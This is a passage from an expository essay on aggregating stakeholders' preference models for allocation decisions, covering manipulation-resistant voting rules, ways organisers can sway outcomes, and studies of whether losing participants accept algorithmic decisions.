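3. It gives each possible policy the lowest score that any of these medians would give it.
4. It chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest.

With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per person, the most that participant $i$ can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

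$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the questions cover the features well. Asking four times as many questions therefore halves the possible gain. Participants can't influence $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the questions and not on the answers.

The loss of total benefit is at most roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the questions cover the features that matter for the best policy. More participants reduce the first term but increase the second, so each person has to answer more questions as the group grows.

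The guarantees also depend on assumptions that often fail in allocation problems. The organisers must be able to choose the average value of each feature separately, for example by raising the average need of recipients without making the drives longer. A charity whose neediest recipients are far away can't do that. The proof also assumes that the median of people's weights approaches the average as more people join, which wouldn't happen if 70% shared one set of priorities and 30% another.

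A median that resists one liar may not resist a group of colluding participants. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* presents a rule that limits how much colluders can change the final ranking, even if they are a large minority. But the rule assumes that the honest voters share one true ranking, so it doesn't suit stakeholders with different values.

### Drawing lots and voting on pairs

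Random dictatorship, which follows the report of one randomly drawn stakeholder for each decision, removes the incentive to lie. A stakeholder's report matters only if they are drawn, and an honest report then gets them what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because the rule uses chance.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used preference models fitted to real people's answers to calculate how much of the best possible benefit random dictatorship would lose. They measured each policy's benefit by how much better it was than tossing a coin between two options. The table shows the loss and the average majority margin, which is the gap between the shares of people who favour each option.

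| Data | Benefit lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points |

Random dictatorship loses less when people agree more, since it then matters less whom the organisers draw. In the worst case, it can lose nearly all the benefit, for example when one person has a strong preference and everyone else has a weak opposite one. The figures also give more weight to people who answered consistently.

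Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that voting on each two-option decision separately is strategyproof. An honest model votes as its participant prefers in every decision, so the participant can't gain by submitting a different one. If the organisers use majority votes, though, participants who are always in the minority still lose every dispute.

They also describe every possible strategyproof rule in terms of menus. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they can bring about, and the rule gives them their favourite from it. The menu depends only on the other participants' reports, so a person can't add to it by changing their own. This description helps organisers check a proposed rule, but not find a good one. When Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote, an explicit list of all the strategyproof rules that use chance was still an open problem.

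Voting on pairs works only when there are just two options. An organisation with three could hold two votes in a row, but then whoever sets the order may be able to choose the winner. In the earlier cycle example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the organisers start with A against B, A wins the first vote but loses the second to C, so C is the final winner. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with C against A, B wins.

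### Changing the result without changing a ballot

Organisers can influence the result in many other ways, and a strategyproof rule does not prevent them. Each change below produces a different winner in the delivery example, even though all the stakeholders are honest.

| Change | Rule | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the school's annex as a separate recipient | Borda count | Shelter | School |
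| Leave closeness off the survey | Any familiar rule | School or Shelter | Pantry |
| Measure closeness from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10 | Averaged weights | School | Shelter |
| Recruit two more people who favour need | Averaged weights | School | Shelter |

Suppose the annex scores (0, 9), within one point of the school on closeness. School's supporters rank the annex second, and Shelter's supporters rank it last. School now gets 11 Borda points and Shelter gets 9, because adding the annex lowers Shelter's rank on three of the five ballots. A recipient could also do this by registering each of its buildings separately. With averaged weights, the annex would make no difference.

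Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem in training chatbots, where a language model may produce many versions of one answer. Pooling can act like a Borda count there, so the number of near-copies can change the scores. Their remedy gives each option less weight when it has close neighbours, and they prove that adding a near-copy then hardly changes the scores. The proof assumes that people choose between near-copies almost at random. A program given only rankings could not detect this, since all five stakeholders rank the school above its annex. The organisers still have to decide how similar two options must be to count as near-copies.

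Leaving out a feature can have an even larger effect. If the survey mentions only need, all five people will choose the needier recipient every time. The system will then send the food to Pantry with apparently unanimous support, even though three of them rank it last.

The change of units works because the weights have to sum to one. When closeness runs only from 0 to 1, its weight must be ten times as large to have the same effect. Rescaling each person's weights to sum to one then shrinks the weights of School's supporters more than those of Shelter's supporters. No individual ranking changes, but Shelter wins by 0.934 to 0.933. Few people would notice such a change, and organisers could easily make it by accident.

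Recruiting two more people who share the views of Shelter's supporters raises the average weight on need to 0.43, enough for Shelter to win. Counting the two existing supporters' votes twice has the same effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that voting weights give power to whoever sets them, and that pooling also weights people's views, through the choice of who answers the questions. By contrast, the staff's 46% share in Pittsburgh was visible, and the participants had chosen it.

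Creating fake accounts has the same effect as recruiting extra participants. Taking the median does not prevent this, because two fake accounts would give Shelter's supporters four of the seven reports and raise the median weight on need from 0.2 to 0.6. In a random dictatorship, someone with two accounts is twice as likely to be drawn as someone with one.

The consensus test for chatbot rules could be especially sensitive to fake accounts. Each statement got only about 49 votes from the smaller opinion group. If 42 of those agreed, along with 86% of the larger group, the statement would score about 0.74 and be included. Two additional votes against it from the smaller group would cut the score to about 0.71, below the cutoff. The fake accounts would have to vote like that group on other statements, or Polis might not place them there. The organisers recruited through a survey company, which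 also makes fake accounts harder to create than on an open website.

### What real participants have done

No one appears to have documented a stakeholder lying to influence one of these systems. That is weak evidence of honesty, because most participants had no reason to lie. The Pittsburgh models never chose a recipient for a real delivery, and people who judged car crashes or imaginary kidney patients had nothing to gain. Participants in the lung exercise, however, had something at stake. Procurement staff emphasised efficiency, which would suit people who have to place organs quickly, but it may also have been their honest view.

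People don't always try to maximise their influence. The Pittsburgh donors, for example, agreed that donors should get the fewest votes, though they might have answered differently if the votes had decided something they cared about.

Automated answers are a more concrete concern. Wojtowicz and colleagues screened out bots when they prepared the Moral Machine data, but they don't report how many there were or whether anyone was trying to influence the results.

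Openness can also make lying easier. If the Pittsburgh participants could have revised their models after seeing each group's average, they would have had much of the information needed to exaggerate effectively. An organisation could reduce this risk by collecting the final models before publishing the averages.

Influence by organisers is much better documented than influence by participants. For example, the organisers of the lung policy handled recruitment and later changed the weights, and those of a chatbot project edited the public's principles. The organisers disclosed all of this, and none of it proves that they intended to manipulate the result.

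## Whether people accept the outcome

Even a proportional rule that is hard to manipulate will fail if the people who lose under it stop participating. A pantry can leave the network after missing out on too many deliveries, and a volunteer can stop driving. But most studies of acceptance have asked people who lost little or nothing.

Studies also tend to treat four different attitudes as one. Suppose a pantry director's preference model helps choose who receives a donation, and the food goes elsewhere.

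- She feels represented if she thinks her model voted as she would have.
- She judges the procedure fair if she approves of how the charity built the models and counted their votes.
- She trusts the organiser if she believes the charity ran the count honestly and will do so next time.
- She accepts the decision if she lets it stand and keeps cooperating, although she still disagrees with it.

A person can think an algorithm is fair, trust the organization that uses it, or consider its policy legitimate without holding the other two attitudes. One Pittsburgh volunteer called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after seeing the staff's priorities. Accepting a loss doesn't by itself show that someone considers the policy legitimate, since a director may give in only because she needs next week's delivery.

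People's sense of being represented is a poor guide to whether they are. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) compares methods that fill in people's missing opinions. Methods that predict from the answers of like-minded people were accurate for individuals but did worst on almost every measure of how well they reproduced the group's overall pattern of opinion. Every participant could therefore rightly approve of her own model even though the combined result misrepresents the group. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), which concerns agents that represent people in household energy decisions, warns that helping to build a model may also lead people to trust it too much.

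Whether a procedure has rightful authority is a philosophical question, separate from whether people accept it, and surveys cannot settle it because they measure only what people believe. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, summarise two answers. For Jürgen Habermas, democratic authority rests on inclusive and reasoned public deliberation. For Joshua Cohen, decisions must be justified by arguments that everybody can reasonably accept. On either view, a count of predicted votes that nobody debated could lack authority even if every participant were happy with it. People may also reject a procedure that does have rightful authority.

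### Dividing chores and snacks

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may judge the same outcome fair or unfair depending on the process that produced it. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of control that affect this judgment. Process control is influence over the evidence and the rules, and outcome control is the power to appeal or change the result. Preference models give stakeholders process control, but usually no way to change a particular decision.

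Two laboratory studies tested this with Spliddit, a website that divides goods or chores according to what each person enters. Spliddit doesn't predict votes, and its users state their own tastes rather than their views on who deserves what. The studies are therefore evidence about algorithms that make decisions for a group, and only indirectly about virtual democracy.

*Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) reports two studies. In the larger one, 103 people in 33 groups divided chores such as mopping a floor and washing dishes, and then did them. Sixteen groups divided the chores using a program called Spliddit, and 17 did so by discussion. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the fairness of their own share at 6.0 after a discussion and 4.76 after using the program. Their ratings were much the same after they finished the work, so the gap didn't depend on how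 they had imagined the chores.

Interviews suggest some reasons. People who had volunteered for a chore felt they had only themselves to blame, and assumed that others who had volunteered were content too. Group members could also make concessions to one another, which Spliddit doesn't allow. But while people who said they tend to lead groups rated the group's division as much fairer after a discussion, those who said they have little influence saw hardly any difference. Some of the advantage of discussion may therefore go to the people who talk most.

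Lee and colleagues' 2019 experiment added explanation and outcome control. Seventy-one people in 23 groups divided drinks, crisps and chocolate that they took home. They rated Spliddit's division, then saw an explanation of the method along with everyone's entries, and rated it again. Finally they could try out changes, discuss them and alter the division together. The researchers report ratings separately for people who started out satisfied and dissatisfied. Combined, they come to these averages:

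| Stage | Fairness of own share | Fairness for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Spliddit's division | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| After the explanation | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| After discussion and the chance to change it | 6.0 | 5.9 |

The explanation hardly changed the averages because it made some people more accepting and others less. Some had pitied a companion for getting an item, then learned that he had really wanted it. Others learned that someone had received far less than they had, by the program's own measure. One participant agreed that the division was "technically fair" but said it never felt fair, because he hadn't been able to tell the others what he wanted.

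Only five of the 23 groups changed anything in the last stage, but ratings rose in many more groups than that. Many people tried alternatives and found nothing better. This is encouraging for organisers who fear that people with a right of appeal would overturn every decision. However, all the groups went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage combined discussion with the power to make changes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the order, the discussion and the power to make changes on the ratings.

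Seeing the numbers also discouraged some people from objecting. Seven found it hard to say they were unhappy because the points they had entered suggested they should be satisfied. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more and was willing to take it. A third participant pointed out how far this would lower the giver's score, and the group left the division unchanged. A stakeholder who disagrees with her own preference model could face the same pressure, and organisers might mistake her silence for acceptance.

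### A vote that every participant lost

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, come closest to testing whether people on the losing side accept a decision made by counting predicted votes. They recruited 181 American workers online to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Every participant then learned that each decision had gone against their vote.

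The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to first talk with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, they randomly assigned about half to see a map of interviewed people, arranged by how much a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Clicking on a person played clips from that person's interview. Participants who had been interviewed could find themselves on the map and dispute the prediction.

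| Attitude | Effect of the map | Effect of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the group decided | +0.77 | not significant |
| Trust | +0.71 | not significant |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | +0.34 (borderline) | not significant |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 (borderline) | +0.51 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and each gives the effect of one feature without the other. By the usual conventions, 0.7 is a fairly large effect and 0.3 a small one. Willingness to abide by the decision is the closest measure here of accepting a loss, and the map raised it only half as much as it raised trust. An organisation that measured only trust would therefore have overestimated how well the people who lost out accepted the decision. The estimate for willingness to abide is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

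The interview made people feel heard but did not make them noticeably more trusting, and it seems to have weakened the map's effect on trust. Among people who had given an interview, the map raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took defeat harder. If that is right, building a model of each stakeholder could raise expectations and make losing more disappointing. Some participants judged the process by its results. One said that "they must have listened" when a vote went his or her way, and that they had not listened when it didn't.

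No wage or hiring rule depended on the vote, so nobody suffered a real loss. The researchers also fixed the result in advance so that everyone lost, by selecting the people on each participant's map so that average predicted support matched the outcome they wanted to show. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real, and one decided that they were after hearing a recording of his or her own voice. This was an acceptable way to run an experiment, but the map increased people's trust in a fixed result, which shows how far a procedure's perceived legitimacy can differ from its actual legitimacy.

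### Real money in Winterthur

In the Swiss city of Winterthur, a foundation invites residents chosen by lot to distribute about 400,000 francs a year to cultural projects. Yang and Scheurer describe the 2025 round, in which 38 residents considered 121 proposals and funded 43.

The committee first agreed on eight aims, such as arousing curiosity and supporting newcomers. Each member then spread 15 points over the aims, which produced shared weights much like an averaged weight vector. Members also proposed how much of the budget should follow these aims, with the rest following their individual votes. The proposed share for the aims ranged from 20% to 80% but averaged almost exactly half, so the committee split the budget equally between the aims and the votes.

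An extended version of equal shares combined individual votes with weighted aims. Each of the 36 voters had a share of about 5,300 francs, and the most important aim, with a weight of 19%, had about 36,000. Small groups discussed how well the projects served each aim and awarded them points accordingly. The program funded a project only if its supporters' combined shares could cover the cost, which it divided among them in proportion to their support. Afterwards everybody got a receipt showing which projects their share had paid for.

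Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 22 were satisfied with their opportunities to take part, eight were rather satisfied and two were rather dissatisfied. One wrote that they had clearly been in the minority but were still "quite satisfied". Yet several members said they hadn't understood how the program worked, and one was reassured to know that "somehow everything was taken into account". Some of the approval therefore reflected trust in the organisers rather than an informed judgment of the rule.

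The losses in Winterthur fell mainly on the applicants behind the 78 rejected proposals, and the survey didn't include them. The members who answered had accepted an invitation that most people decline, met several times and received 500 francs each. One author had helped design the process, and the other worked for the foundation. Members never saw what a different rule would have funded. The researchers calculated that funding the projects with the most individual points would have supported 35 projects instead of 43.

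The previous year's committee provides some evidence about outcome control. A program using equal shares divided the first half of the money, and the members could review the result before approving it. They made one small change, so, as with the snacks, people who could overrule the program mostly chose not to.

### What people outside the process think

An experiment in Zurich comes closest to isolating the effect of the voting rule. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes how participants compared two invented outcomes for projects they had voted on. One came from funding the most popular projects first, and the other from equal shares. Participants learned that the popular-first outcome spent more of the money on projects the average voter had approved, while equal shares gave more voters at least one project they wanted. According to Yang and Scheurer, people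 in such experiments consider equal shares fairer and more legitimate. However, nobody lost a real project, and the comparison may have depended on which advantages the researchers pointed out.

Equal shares can also reduce the number of people whose projects go unfunded. In Aarau it funded 17 of 33 projects, while the usual rule would have funded seven, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). That left 16 groups of applicants without funding instead of 26. This may well help a city avoid conflict, but it is little evidence of how the 16 groups felt.

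Surveys of the general public reach people who had no part in the process, but their questions are about AI in the abstract. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. Voters were less keen in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, where an "AI mayor" candidate lost support from one election to the next and received only 516 votes in 2022. Neither result is about a system that models residents' own priorities, so they mainly show that people who approve of AI in a survey may not choose it in practice.

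The public-input projects for chatbots provide little evidence about whether people accept the outcome, because they measured agreement with proposed rules. The mental health project ended with hardly any participants on the losing side who could be asked whether they accepted the result, and OpenAI never asked its participants to accept or reject the final proposals.

| Study | People who answered | Real loss | Non-participants asked |
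|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Baykal, second study | 103 | Yes, an hour's chores at most | No |
| Lee and colleagues | 71 | Yes, snacks worth $1–5 each | No |
| Fulay and colleagues | 181 | No | No, but half had no interview |
| Yang and Scheurer | 32 | Yes, mostly for applicants | No |

### Rule, consultation or contact

Favourable attitudes in these studies could come from the aggregation rule, from being consulted, or from spending time with the researchers. The case for the rule is the weakest. The Zurich experiment suggests that people can appreciate a proportional result when someone explains its advantages. But the Pittsburgh participants approved of a Borda count without seeing any alternative, and some of Winterthur's members approved of a calculation they couldn't follow, so they might have been just as pleased with another rule.

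Consultation itself has a measurable effect. Participants in Fulay and colleagues' study felt heard even though their interviewer was a program, so the feeling didn't come merely from liking a friendly researcher. But feeling heard didn't lead to trust, which rose when people could see and listen to other participants. The discussions in the two Spliddit studies and the group models in Pittsburgh offered the same opportunity. Learning other people's reasons may matter more than expressing one's own, though the map also showed people how the vote had supposedly gone, which could explain part of its effect.

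No study has varied contact with the researchers, so nobody knows how much it contributes to acceptance, but there are reasons to suspect that it matters. The participants in Pittsburgh and Winterthur who praised the process were answering questions from people who had helped to create it. People also tend to behave more generously in public. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites an experiment in which people allocated 75% to their group when others could see the decision and 30% when it was private. Someone who tells an interviewer that she accepts losing a delivery may feel differently when her shelves are empty. A charity could find out by having an outside organisation survey all its recipients, including those without models, some months after the system starts allocating deliveries.

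### When none of the options is good enough

Acceptance can also mean little because the questions people were asked were too narrow. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, make this objection to preference elicitation, or collecting people's preferences so that a program can act on them. Their example is San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and a program introduced in 2011 assigned children to them.

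The city hoped that the system would make schools more diverse and access to them more equal. By 2018 the school board had voted to redesign it, partly because families' rankings were segregated by race and income. Even if every child had received a first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. Families without a car or a convenient bus route couldn't use many of the 72 elementary schools on offer. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods rather than a better chance of a place across town, which families couldn't express by ranking the existing schools.

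Each family in this case ranked schools for its own child, whereas participants in virtual democracy judge how to treat everybody. Robertson and Salehi suggest, as one remedy, asking families for weighted priorities, such as closeness or language programmes, which is what a linear preference model contains. They also accept that collecting preferences can build trust where stakeholders have fairly equal power, and cite the Pittsburgh project as an example.

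The core of the objection still applies. A stakeholder comparing a pantry with a shelter can't say that the charity should collect more food, buy a van or help a poor neighbourhood open its first pantry. Her 50 answers show how she would share out a shortage, and an organisation could misread them as consent to the shortage. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, found the same limit in interviews with people who run participatory AI projects. In several public bodies, stakeholders could influence how a system worked but not whether to have one.

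One reply is to let stakeholders write the list of features. Pittsburgh's features came from interviews, and Finocchiaro, Abebe and Shirali, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, go further by involving participants in choosing the goal that an allocation should maximise. The Winterthur committee could even influence which options existed, because it published its eight aims before anyone applied for money and residents could propose projects to suit them. This approach is open to a city or foundation that invites projects, but not to a kidney exchange, which can't invite new kinds of patient.

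Organisers could also hold a discussion before fitting any models. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) quotes a researcher on a resource-allocation project whose stakeholders often finished the comparisons with very different priorities than they started with. A person might begin by wanting resources nearby, then wonder about poverty and income because others would care about them. A discussion would let people hear those concerns directly and might turn up options the organisers missed. But it would also make participants' answers less independent. In Winterthur, members were far more likely to vote for projects that other groups had supported. The 2017 experiment suggests that confident speakers may benefit most from discussion.

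Stakeholders could also have the right to revise or withdraw their models. Delgado and colleagues point out that without this right, a model may keep voting for an unspecified time after its owner has changed her mind. Participants in the study of energy agents could edit or delete their agent's description at any time, and had a month to withdraw from that stage of the research. But few people may use such a right, just as few of Habermolt's users corrected their agents. A charity could instead let each model expire after a year unless its owner renews it, so that doing nothing no longer counts as agreement. It would then have to decide how to handle the votes of people who don't reply, since dropping them would give more say to those with time to spare.

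Stakeholders can't get another van or a better school through these rights alone; they also need a way to address whoever controls the budget. The survey could help if it let people answer "neither of these is acceptable" and explain why, and if the organisation published how often they chose that answer. The program would still have to send each day's food somewhere, but the organisation could no longer present a forced choice as approval.
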